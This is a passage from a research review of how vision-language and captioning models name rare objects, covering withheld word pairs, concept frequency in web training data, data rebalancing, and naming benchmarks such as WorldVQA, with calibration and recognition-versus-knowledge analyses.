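Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, removed combinations of words from the training data but kept the individual words. They chose 24 pairs, such as "black cat", "red bus" and "eat" with "man", and trained models on MS COCO without the pictures whose captions contained a given pair. For "black cat", this left many pictures of other cats and other black things. A model then wrote five captions for each test picture that showed the pair, and the researchers checked whether any caption contained the pair.

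When a pair of words was withheld from training, UpDown produced it for 6.5% of the pictures, and an older model, Show, Attend and Tell, produced it for 3.0%. UpDown trained on the full data produced the pair for 33.3%. People often leave such details out of captions, which may explain why even this figure is low. On pictures where all five human captions contained the pair, the fully trained model produced it 75.2% of the time.

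The models usually named the object correctly but avoided the missing combination. They described one small plane as "a white and green airplane" and a man eating as a man sitting with a plate of food. Word frequency can't explain this, because "small" and "plane" were still common in the training data but no longer appeared together.

A different kind of model had no such trouble. Nikolaus and colleagues trained a ranking model, which writes nothing and scores how well a given caption matches a picture. It had to find the correct captions among those of 1,000 other pictures, chosen so that each contained one word of the pair but not both. The right pair appeared among its top five for 46.3% of pictures without the training examples and 47.0% with them. The picture and the words evidently contained what was needed, and the trouble arose when a model had to generate the sentence. (Matching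 is also an easier task, since somebody else has already written the unusual caption.)

Nikolaus and colleagues then trained one model to do both jobs and let it re-rank its own candidate captions. This raised the share of pictures captioned with the missing pair from 6.5% to 13.2%, well under half of what full training achieves. The model used 1,882 distinct words on the test pictures, up from UpDown's 1,162. Colours improved most, while sizes stayed near zero, even though full training let UpDown describe objects as big or small fairly often. Nikolaus and colleagues suspect that the fully trained model had learned only which nouns tend to come with "big", such as "truck".

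CLIP, which also matches images with text instead of writing captions, may depend on word counts in a different way. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on pictures of objects that appeared separately in its training data but never together. How often each object appeared in that data predicts how well CLIP does on the new combination.

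### From no examples to a few

The ideal experiment would train the same captioning model separately with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of a word, and plot how often it uses the word correctly. None of these studies did that. Their results are scattered points from different models, objects and pictures.

| Model and objects | Examples in the paired data | Right name used |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model, five withheld objects | none | 1.2% |
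| The same model and objects | all of MS COCO's | 84.0% |
| Captioning model trained on MS COCO only, 52 rare objects | median of 27 mentions | 2.9% |
| Novel Object Captioner, 638 objects | none, but outside pictures and text | 24.7% |
| Novel Object Captioner, 52 rare objects | median of 27 mentions, plus outside pictures and text | 35.2% |

A model trained only on MS COCO did hardly better with a few dozen mentions of a word than with none. Yet about 20 stray image-text pairs clearly improved LLaVA's performance on toothbrushes. Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning from fewer examples. The number of examples a word needs may not be fixed, since it depends on what the model has already learned.

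Unlike a model trained on a few pairs of a picture and its word, a model trained on none is never rewarded for connecting the two. It can name the object only by using what it has learned about related things, separate data, or examples that leaked into its training set. Changing the decoding helps little. None of LLaVA's most probable descriptions of banana pictures contained "banana", and the word appeared only when the researchers sampled descriptions of the same pictures repeatedly.

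From a few image-caption pairs containing a word, a model learns a little about how to use the word and perhaps a weak link between the word and the picture. Re-ranking or a smaller penalty for rarity can then build on what it learned. A frequency cut-off removes even this limited exposure.

*Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) measures how often a model names an object as the visual evidence for it increases, without changing the model's training. The experiment replaced the part of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image input that covered one object, such as a truck, with features taken from pictures of another, such as a giraffe. When a single feature vector filled the whole area, LLaVA named the new object in about 15% of its captions. This share rose steadily with the number of different vectors, reaching 51% with all the vectors of a real object. Features pooled from four objects led LLaVA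 to name the new object more often than features from one (59.3% against 50.0%).

LLaVA could already name these objects, and its weights stayed fixed, so only the evidence changed. The word appeared more often as the evidence grew richer, as expected if evidence competes with the prior. The experiment can't show how many examples a model needs to learn a word.

### Teaching a name from a few pictures

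*Learning like a Child* (2015) added words such as "quidditch" and "samisen" (a Japanese string instrument) to an already trained captioning model, using a few captioned pictures. According to Venugopalan and colleagues, the model could still describe what it had learned before.

Newer methods often keep most of the model fixed and learn only a vector for the new name. In *Seeing Before Naming*, Adineera and Kim (2026) adjust this vector using both example pictures and sentences in which the name would make sense. With 16 pictures per category, their method classified 74.35% of test pictures correctly across four subject areas, compared with 72.45% for an earlier method that also learns names from a few examples. The gain is small, and choosing from a list of categories is easier than producing the name unprompted in a caption.

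Naming may also change how a model represents what it sees. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on arbitrary names for shapes, using people's names, ordinary nouns or random strings such as "5F1FT3". The training tasks included naming a shape, answering yes-or-no questions and choosing between two options. Afterwards, simple classifiers could extract more information about the shapes from the models' internal layers. If that holds for real objects, a lack of names would weaken a model's visual information as well as its vocabulary.

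Teaching a model to draw a thing from its name may do little to help it use that name in captions. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) studies models that can both generate and describe pictures, and teaches them made-up names for simple visual features such as the position of an object. One model put objects in the right place in around 97% of the pictures it generated from these names. When asked to state the positions in words, it was right less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

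A user can also supply a name in the prompt, without further training. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one picture of an object with an invented name, along with four other captioned pictures. They then showed an altered version of the object and asked for the best word for it. Some objects were entirely new, some were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and some were ordinary things with new names, such as a chair called a "blomwich".

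The models adopted the invented name most often for entirely new objects and least often for ordinary ones, which they tended to keep calling "chair". A single example was often enough when no other name was available, but an established name was hard to replace. Competition between words has the same effect in captions, but this experiment kept the number of examples at one.

After learning a new name, the models applied it too widely. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how well the name still suited an object after the researchers had changed its shape or removed parts. About halfway through the series of changes, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. When Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL two completely different objects, it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. A model can therefore extend a name learned from one picture to things that merely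 look similar, so teaching it rare words this way may cause new naming errors.

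## Concept frequency in web-scale training data

Withholding a concept from a model's training data requires retraining the model, so researchers have done it for only a few concepts at a time. Web-scale datasets allow a broader comparison because they contain millions or billions of pictures with text from web pages, and some concepts appear millions of times while others hardly appear at all. Researchers can count how often thousands of concepts appear in such a dataset and check how well a model trained on it recognises each one. These counts predict performance fairly well, but it is harder to establish whether frequency causes the differences, because rare things differ from common ones in other ways.

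### Counting thousands of concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets for testing models. They took class names from classification tests, such as "tench" (a fish) and "alley", and nouns from the captions and prompts of other tests. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets, the largest being LAION-400M, with about 400 million image-text pairs.

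Udandarao and colleagues counted the image-caption pairs for each concept in three steps. First, a program reduced the nouns in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contain each one. Next, the image-tagging model RAM++ identified concepts in the pictures, using a short description of each concept written by GPT-4. The researchers kept only the more confident tags, so they missed some pictures but counted fewer wrong ones. Finally, they counted the pairs in which the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

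The third step matters because web captions often have little to do with their pictures. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, the caption and the picture shared no concept. In YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs with the users' own text, the figure was 36%. A manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar results, 7% and 40.5%.

The method counts a caption towards a name of several words if all the words appear anywhere in the caption. A caption about a snake crossing a road at night would therefore count towards "night snake", a species, unless the image tagger rejected the picture.

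Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions, but handled synonyms and ambiguous words more carefully. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept, such as "running shoe" for "sneaker", and searched the LAION captions for all of them. They then used another language model to check whether each caption referred to the concept, which removed captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods from the count for "tiger". They adjusted the definitions given to this model until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a small sample referred to the right concept. "Samoyed" needed a definition that mentioned a white herding dog, because the word also names a people in Siberia.

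Both groups found a long tail of rare concepts. More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were extremely rare for the size of the dataset. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, with correlations between the datasets' counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97, although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering.

### What the straight line means

To relate the counts to performance, Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models. In zero-shot classification, such a model receives a picture and a list of class names and picks the name that fits best, without any training on that test. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the concept's count $f$:

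$$\text{accuracy}(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) for concepts grouped by count. All three models use the same type of image encoder. CC-3M and CC-12M are smaller web datasets with about 3 million and 12 million pairs.

| Training data | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
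| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

For CC-12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points from the 1–10 group to the 1,000–10,000 group. These groups are three factors of ten apart, so $b$ is about 10.5 points per factor of ten. A straight line between them predicts 36% and 47% for the two middle groups, where the actual figures are 32% and 46%. On this line, doubling the number of examples adds about 3 points. A concept with 30 examples needs 270 more to gain 10.5 points, then another 2,700 for the next 10.5, and another 27,000 for the next. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as models needing exponentially more data for linear improvements.

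For LAION-400M the line is flatter, at about 6.2 points per factor of ten, so a gain of 10 points takes about 40 times as many examples. But LAION-400M's concepts with ten or fewer examples did better (52.1%) than CC-12M's concepts with 100 to 1,000 (45.7%). The number of examples a model needs evidently depends on the rest of its training data. This fits the finding that about 20 stray pairs were enough to improve LLaVA's detection of toothbrushes.

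Models did about as well on concepts with a count of zero in LAION-400M as on those with counts of one to ten. Some of the zero-count concepts probably do appear in the data, under another name or in pictures that the tagger missed. Udandarao and colleagues therefore left them out of their main analysis, but the overall trend held when they were included.

The trend also held in several control experiments. Test pictures of common concepts might have more near-copies in the training data, so Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained on a set of 200 million pictures after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures were removed. Its accuracy was considerably lower, but still rose with the logarithm of the concept count. They found the same pattern in models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs, and when they counted concepts only in captions or only in pictures. The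 trend line bends downward for some very common concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M, perhaps because words like "watch" and "bear" have several meanings and "dog" covers a great variety of animals.

The line compares different concepts within one model, but the claim about exponential data assumes that a single concept would follow the same line as its examples increase. The results of Parashar and colleagues allow a rough check. They tested two CLIP models of the same size, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B, which is about five times larger. For a model of this size, the line predicts a gain of about 4.3 points from five times as many examples. Across nine classification datasets, the rarest fifth of concepts gained 5.9 points and the other concepts gained 2.9. The prediction is about right on average, although the larger dataset also contained more of everything else.

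Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of their rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among these, each additional point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts.

The evidence from 24 image generators is weaker. The main measure was how attractive the pictures were, which has little to do with whether the model has learned a name, and people's ratings did not follow the trend consistently.

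### Changing only the name

Word frequency usually tracks concept frequency, but a common thing can have a rare name. Parashar and colleagues replaced the class names given to CLIP with their most frequent synonyms. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION. The model and test pictures stayed the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the words.

| Accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M | Original name | Most frequent synonym |
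|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rarest fifth of concepts | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, other concepts | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Nine datasets, rarest fifth | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Nine datasets, other concepts | 65.7% | 67.8% |

The new names improved accuracy, and on average they seem to have helped rare concepts more. Most of that extra benefit comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with only ten classes. Its rarest fifth is two classes, whose accuracy rose by 18 points. Without EuroSAT, the average gain is 2.6 points for the rarest fifth and 2.5 for the others.

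On ImageNet, using more frequent synonyms only narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare concepts from 9.6 points to 9.2. Rare names therefore explain some of CLIP's mistakes but little of its difficulty with rare concepts. The frequent synonym may also be clearer. When Parashar and colleagues asked two image generators for a "thorn apple", a flower, one added thorns and the other drew an apple with thorns. Both produced the flower when given its more frequent name, "datura".

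A captioning model could always write "ATM" instead of "cash machine", or "sitting" instead of "sits", without harm. But if the thing it must name is rare, there may be no correct name that is common in the training data.

### What people leave out

Captions are also a poor guide to how often things appear in pictures, because people don't mention everything they see. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) study this habit, known as reporting bias, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. A fan posting a photograph of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than that 37 people are standing behind a field. In the simple model of word use that came with the MS COCO captions, such information has a high $q$, because it is often visible, and a low $p$, because people seldom mention it.

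Kamath and colleagues looked at four types of language that people tend to leave out of captions: spatial relations, counts, negation, and what happens before or after the moment in the picture. They searched training data for keywords such as "right of" and checked samples by hand to remove false matches such as "right of way". They estimate that spatial language occurs in 0.1% of LAION-2B captions, negation in 0.1%, temporal language in 0.2% and counts in 1.7%, compared with 3.2% for the single word "black".

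A concept can appear in many training captions without a model learning it. CLIP models trained on LAION scored 26% to 31% on spatial relations, where guessing would give 25%. Yet even if only 0.1% of two billion captions described spatial relations, that would be two million captions, far more than most of the objects in the study by Udandarao and colleagues had.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that spatial and temporal relations are difficult because they look so different from one image to the next. Black shoes and a black horse share a colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common. Across 32 CLIP models of various sizes, errors on ImageNet fell steeply with more training data, but errors on spatial and temporal questions did not. Some models that generate text do much better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL answered 98.3% of the spatial questions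 correctly, but its training data is not public, so the reason is hard to determine.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether the omissions come from people's habits by having workers caption the same 100 MS COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each type of language.

| Instructions | Spatial | Counts | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
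| Original MS COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (a dataset of detailed captions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Asking for all four types | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The pictures were the same each time, so apart from chance variation between workers, most of the differences must come from the instructions. Workers mostly added what the instructions asked for. The original MS COCO instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, which may be part of why nine captioning systems trained on the dataset never wrote "thrown".

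Objects that seem too obvious to mention probably have the same problem, though Kamath and colleagues did not test object names. Counting words in captions would make these objects look rare, even though models have seen many pictures of them without the word.

### Why the correlation may mislead

Rare concepts may be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to how often they appear in training data. Many of the concepts in *Let It Wag!* are bird species and aircraft types, such as the Airbus A310, that differ from similar ones only in small details. A model might confuse them even after training on many examples.

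Udandarao and colleagues pooled results from different tests, so some of the slope they measured could reflect how difficult each test was. A common concept such as "dog" may come from a test with ten very different classes, while a rare aircraft may come from a test with 100 similar ones.

Parashar and colleagues looked at each of their nine datasets separately. Accuracy was higher for frequent concepts in most of them, but the difference varied widely. For bird species, accuracy was 69.1% on the more common four fifths and 40.1% on the rarest fifth. For dishes, it was slightly higher on the rarest fifth, at 82.5% against 80.4% for the rest. A dataset of textures also broke the pattern, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

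A study of emotions illustrates how hard it is to separate frequency from difficulty. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to name the emotion in 495 short videos, 45 for each of 11 emotions. The models' training data is not public, so the study used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a stand-in.

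An emotion word's frequency in English books correlated strongly with the models' F1 scores for that emotion, with coefficients of 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini scored 0.60 out of 1 on happiness but 0.09 on helplessness. The models' mistakes also went mostly in one direction. They often labelled disappointment as sadness but rarely the reverse, as expected if common words displace rare ones.

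Agarwal and colleagues also tested two video classifiers, which had similar trouble. One scored 0.70 on happiness and 0.18 on contempt. Since these classifiers never learned from text, word frequency in books can't be the reason. But they had seen few training videos of contempt, so their results don't show whether the cause is a shortage of examples or the subtlety of the expression. Agarwal and colleagues describe the book counts as a non-causal proxy. With only 11 emotions, one or two unusual ones could also change the correlation considerably.

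The largest limitation of the CLIP results for captioning is that CLIP does not generate text. It chooses from a list that already contains the right name, so it lacks a captioning model's language prior, which favors common words as a sentence is written. In principle, CLIP's score measures how well a text fits a picture, regardless of how common the text is. If CLIP still does badly on rare concepts, the more likely reason is that it has learned too little about what they look like or how their names relate to the picture. A captioning model that uses CLIP as its image encoder may inherit this weakness, and its language prior also makes rare names compete with common words. The correlation for CLIP may therefore understate the effect of frequency on captions, though none of these studies measured that.

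Parashar and colleagues tested systems that answer in words on some rare concepts, and LLaVA-1.5 recognised none of them. But the sample was small, and they did not compare it with an equal number of common concepts.

### Changing the mix of training data

Rebalancing comes closer to a causal test, because researchers change how often a model sees rare things and compare it with a model that had the usual mix. A common method, due to Xu and colleagues, limits the head. As *PolyGen* (2026) describes it, every concept with a count above a threshold $t$ gets the sampling probability

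$$P(c) = \frac{t}{\text{count}(c)}$$

and every other concept gets a probability of 1. With a threshold of 20,000, the rule gives a concept that occurs a million times a probability of 2% and leaves one that occurs 500 times alone. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses a related method for a model that generates text. It assigns each picture to its nearest concepts by comparing their vectors, without relying on the caption, and gives pictures of rare concepts more weight. The resulting set has 85 million pictures.

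Capping the number of images of common concepts cannot add examples of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues examined the statistics of a dataset capped at 20,000 images per search phrase and found an average of only about 1,200 per phrase. More than half of the phrases had fewer than 50.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, therefore also show the model rare pictures more often. They group the training pictures into thousands of clusters of similar ones and draw a new sample from each cluster for every pass through the data. The number of pictures from cluster $i$ is

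$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}} \cdot T$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the cluster, $T$ the total number of pictures per pass and $\alpha$ a setting for how much of the original imbalance remains. At $\alpha = 1$ the sample has the same mix as the full dataset, and at 0 all clusters contribute equally. Suppose one cluster has a million pictures and another has 1,000. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the ratio between them shrinks from 1,000 to 1 to about 4 to 1. If a cluster is too small to supply its share, some of its pictures appear several times.

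The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of CLIP models that each saw the same number of pictures, about 106 million.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all clusters equal) | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.4 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| 1 (original mix) | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2 (imbalance exaggerated) | 19.4 | 5.1 |

Reducing the imbalance raised accuracy on the rare concepts from 13.4% to 20.2%, and exaggerating it lowered accuracy to 5.1%. Rebalancing also helped in a longer training run. The rebalanced model scored 46.5% on *Let It Wag!* and 69.2% on ImageNet, compared with 36.2% and 66.2% for a model that saw a fresh random half of the data in each pass.

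This is the best evidence among these studies that frequency itself matters. The models had the same design and amount of training, the rare concepts were equally easy to see in both cases, and accuracy changed step by step with the mix of training pictures. Repeating pictures adds no new ones, so at least some of the gain must come from training on them more often or from training on fewer redundant pictures of common things.

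In the longer training run, accuracy on bird species rose from 50.7% with a fixed random sample to 65.2%, but accuracy on car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7%, presumably because cars are common enough on the web that the method cut their share. Liang and colleagues formed the clusters by how the pictures look, so the experiment changed concept frequency, and word frequency changed only as a side effect.

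Balancing can also come after the main training. Parashar and colleagues collected up to 500 LAION pictures per concept and used them to train a new classifier on top of CLIP, without changing CLIP's own weights. Average accuracy across the nine datasets rose by 3.5 points for the rarest fifth of concepts and by 6.8 for the others, so the balancing widened the gap. The balancing was incomplete because they could find at most one LAION picture for some satellite classes.

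Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL and the two video classifiers on about 1,500 videos, a sixth of those available, with equal numbers per emotion. The models spread their answers more evenly and did better on the rare emotions. This training may have only weakened their preference for common labels, as logit adjustment does, without making them better at recognizing emotions in faces. For counting, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Raising the share of counting examples from 6.9% to 39% increased accuracy only from 50.7% to 54.4%.

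In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) rebalanced the training data of a model that writes its answers, which makes their study the closest of these to captioning. They counted the nouns, objects visible in the pictures, pairs of objects, and ways of asking a question in the 665,000 examples that teach LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions about pictures. On average, the rarest 97% of these items accounted for about 14% of the examples.

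Rare items reportedly cause most of LLaVA's mistakes, but the reported figures don't show this clearly. Half of the mistakes involved the rarest 99.7% of items, so the other half must have involved the most common 0.3%, presumably because most test questions are about common things.

Their remedy has two stages. The first removes examples that contain mostly common items, using a probability like the one in the formula by Xu and colleagues, and leaves 581,000 examples. The second adds synthetic examples about rare items to bring the total back to 665,000. An image generator makes variations of pictures that show rare objects, a captioning model describes them, and a language model turns the descriptions into conversations. For some existing examples, a language model also replaces common words with rarer synonyms, which raises the frequency of the rarer words without changing the picture.

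Song and colleagues report an average gain of 2.28 points over eleven tests. Much of it comes from SEED-Bench-2, where the score rose from 48.7 to 57.4. But a second table gives the original model's score on what appears to be the same test as 57.2. With that score, the gain on SEED-Bench-2 would be only 0.2 points, and the average gain would be about 1.5.

On a set of science questions with pictures, the rebalanced model improved most on questions about more common things, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.6%. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on the rarest 5% of questions, but only from 68.5% to 69.0% on the rarest 20%. The new data may have been better in general, for instance because it had less repetition. All eleven tests consist of questions about pictures, so they don't measure whether the rebalanced model would also use rare names more often in captions.

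## How current models name rare things

The rebalancing experiments mostly scored models on questions or lists of labels. Several newer benchmarks require vision-language models to produce a thing's name, which is closer to captioning. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on 3,500 such questions. The subjects include a bird (the chestnut shortwing), a freesia, the Cape of Good Hope and the EgyptAir logo. The pictures contain no text that would give the answer away. The researchers also compared the pictures with two large web collections and replaced near-copies, so that a model could not answer by remembering a training picture.

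A broader name, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise, counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% of the questions correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. These figures exclude questions about famous people, which many models refuse to answer.

All of those models are now out of date. The newest scores, from Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card for Kimi K3, are 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3, 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced these too. The card uses a variant called ForceAnswer, which presumably doesn't let models decline to answer. Kimi K2.5 had declined 2.1% of the questions, so forcing answers can explain at most 2.1 of the 4.7 points between its score and Kimi K3's.

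Zhou and colleagues tested their questions on five leading models, removed the ones that all five got right, and then randomly dropped some of the remaining easy ones. All five models had missed the same 28% of the questions that were left, so none of them could score above about 72% without lucky second tries. Because easy questions were removed, a score near 50% does not mean that models fail to name half of the things they see.

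The way the test was built may also have favoured the two leaders, Kimi and Gemini 3 Pro, which finished more than nine points ahead of the rest. Moonshot AI makes both the test and the Kimi models, Kimi suggested some of the things to include, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture was good enough evidence for its answer. But GPT also suggested things to include, and the GPT models did poorly.

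### Rarity in WorldVQA

According to Kimi's announcement, *Introducing WorldVQA*, the test's dataset separates common things from rare ones, but the published scores are split only by subject. The evidence on rarity comes from comparing each question's difficulty with the name's frequency rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on web data. Names that most of the five models got right cluster at the frequent end of the vocabulary, and names that few or none got right lie further towards the rare end.

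This agrees with the log-linear relation found for CLIP, and here the models had to write the names themselves. But Zhou and colleagues plot the result as curves and give no accuracy figures for names of a given frequency, so readers can't tell how much accuracy rises when a name is ten times as frequent. They also take the pattern as proof that the hard questions are hard because the things in them are rare, but this correlation is open to the same doubt as the one for CLIP.

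Their conclusion about subjects is less well supported. They call models "pop-culture savvy" and find them shallow on nature and culture, where they often write "flower" instead of naming the species. Yet of the 16 models, all but Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did worse on entertainment than on the test as a whole, and half did better on nature.

### Guessing, declining and broader names

A model that doesn't recognise a bird can guess a species, write "a small brown bird", or admit that it doesn't know. On WorldVQA most models guessed. Zhou and colleagues also asked some of them to state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They then sorted the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

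$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model whose confidence is always 95% and whose accuracy is 47% has a calibration error of 48 points. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this, with a confidence of at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions.

| Model (January 2026) | Right | Declined | Right when it answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
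| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 47.7% | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 47.3% | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 29.3% | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% | 69.0 |

GPT-5.1 declined to answer far more often than the other models in the table and was the only one that regularly reported low confidence, but its calibration error was still large.

WorldVQA's prompt encouraged guessing by asking for as much detail as possible, and the confidence version also asked for a best guess. Without that pressure, generic answers can far outnumber wrong ones, as they did when Angheben and colleagues asked Qwen2.5VL-7B to name flowers, dishes and pets. WorldVQA counts generic and wrong answers together, so its scores don't show how many failures were only generic. The difference matters to people who rely on a caption because they can't see the picture. They may want more detail than "a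 small brown bird", but the wrong species given with 95% confidence would mislead them.

Longer descriptions can be generic too. *Polytropos* (2026) tests what survives when vision-language models describe museum objects. The descriptions mostly kept the culture an object came from but changed its pose, its material or how it was made. Pictures reconstructed from the descriptions were easier to recognise than photographs of the originals, with rates of 53.1% to 58.6% against 49.7% on one set of objects. The paper's explanation is that a model which knows only what kind of thing an object is fills in typical details, which make the picture easy to recognise. The particular object could almost never be identified.

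### Failing to see or failing to know

A model may answer wrongly about a rare thing because it doesn't recognise it or because it knows little about it. The benchmark *SimpleVQA* (2025) separates these causes by following each wrong answer with a simpler question about what the picture shows. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Failing to See or Failing to Know*, running a sequence of tests for each picture. They tested four open models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) on PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and on a second set of questions about plants and animals from the iNaturalist photo collection.

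They first removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white image instead of the picture. In the recognition test that followed, they asked a model whether the picture showed a named thing. To pass, it had to say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names drawn at random from the same group, such as other mammals for a mammal. A model that always says yes fails, and one that answers by coin toss passes one time in 16.

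If the model passed but got the original question wrong, Vo and colleagues asked again with the name included, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A right answer meant the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
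| Recognised it, but lacked the fact even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recognised it, and had the fact only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Answered correctly | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

The shares exclude a further category in the study, degraded images, because Vo and colleagues produced these failures themselves. They blurred, compressed and shrank pictures that a model had recognised until it no longer recognised them. This shows that poor image quality can cause the failure, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

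These figures suggest that missing facts are a much bigger problem than missing recognition. But the recognition test is too easy to measure naming. It supplies the right name, which a captioning model would have to produce itself, and the wrong names are random, so a model can pass without being able to tell close relatives apart. One model matched an insect to the name "pale tussock moth" but gave its range as the East Coast of North America instead of Asia and Europe. It may have lacked the fact, or it may have recognised only that the insect was some sort of moth. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test without identifying the thing precisely enough.

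Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, reached the opposite result with a stricter test. They gave four newer models that reason step by step (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) 1,257 factual questions about things in pictures, taken from the ViQuAE dataset. They then used a language model to check the reasoning behind every wrong answer for how the model had identified the pictured thing. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified it. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of the questions behind these misidentifications correctly. Supplying the name would therefore have corrected about 65% of all the errors.

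The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. The models had evidently learned most of the ViQuAE facts, while facts about moths and plants are more obscure. But how each study measured recognition probably matters more. Min and colleagues counted the names a model produced, while Vo and colleagues counted the names it accepted. The same difference appeared with ptarmigans, when models answered yes to the bird's name in pictures of empty mountains. Min and colleagues' measure is the relevant one for captions.

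Two more studies support the view that models often know a thing in words but fail to connect it with its picture. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), several models scored above 70% when describing cultural concepts from their names. They were worse at recognising the same concepts in pictures, and larger models did not close the gap, though recognition was up to 26.5 points more accurate for concepts that a model could describe. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that giving models the name of the thing pictured improved their answers by about 39% on questions that called for facts about it, but by only about 1% on questions that depended on what it looks like in another picture.

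A model can also name a thing correctly and still fail to recall facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) discarded every picture that a model misidentified and compared its factual answers on the rest with those of a text-only model given the name. Eleven of 14 vision-language models answered less accurately from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its language model alone.

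Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models lose some answers about pictured things because they identify those things after the layers that look up facts. A language model looks up facts about a name in its early layers, but the identity of a pictured thing becomes clear only in the middle or late ones. Copying the early-layer output from the text-only model into LLaVA recovered 35% of the lost answers, while copying it to random positions recovered 16%. Reasoning in words before answering helped 13 of the 14 models, in some cases by 15 points. The problem affects captions that add facts, such as when a building was finished, but not captions that only name things.

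### What reasoning adds

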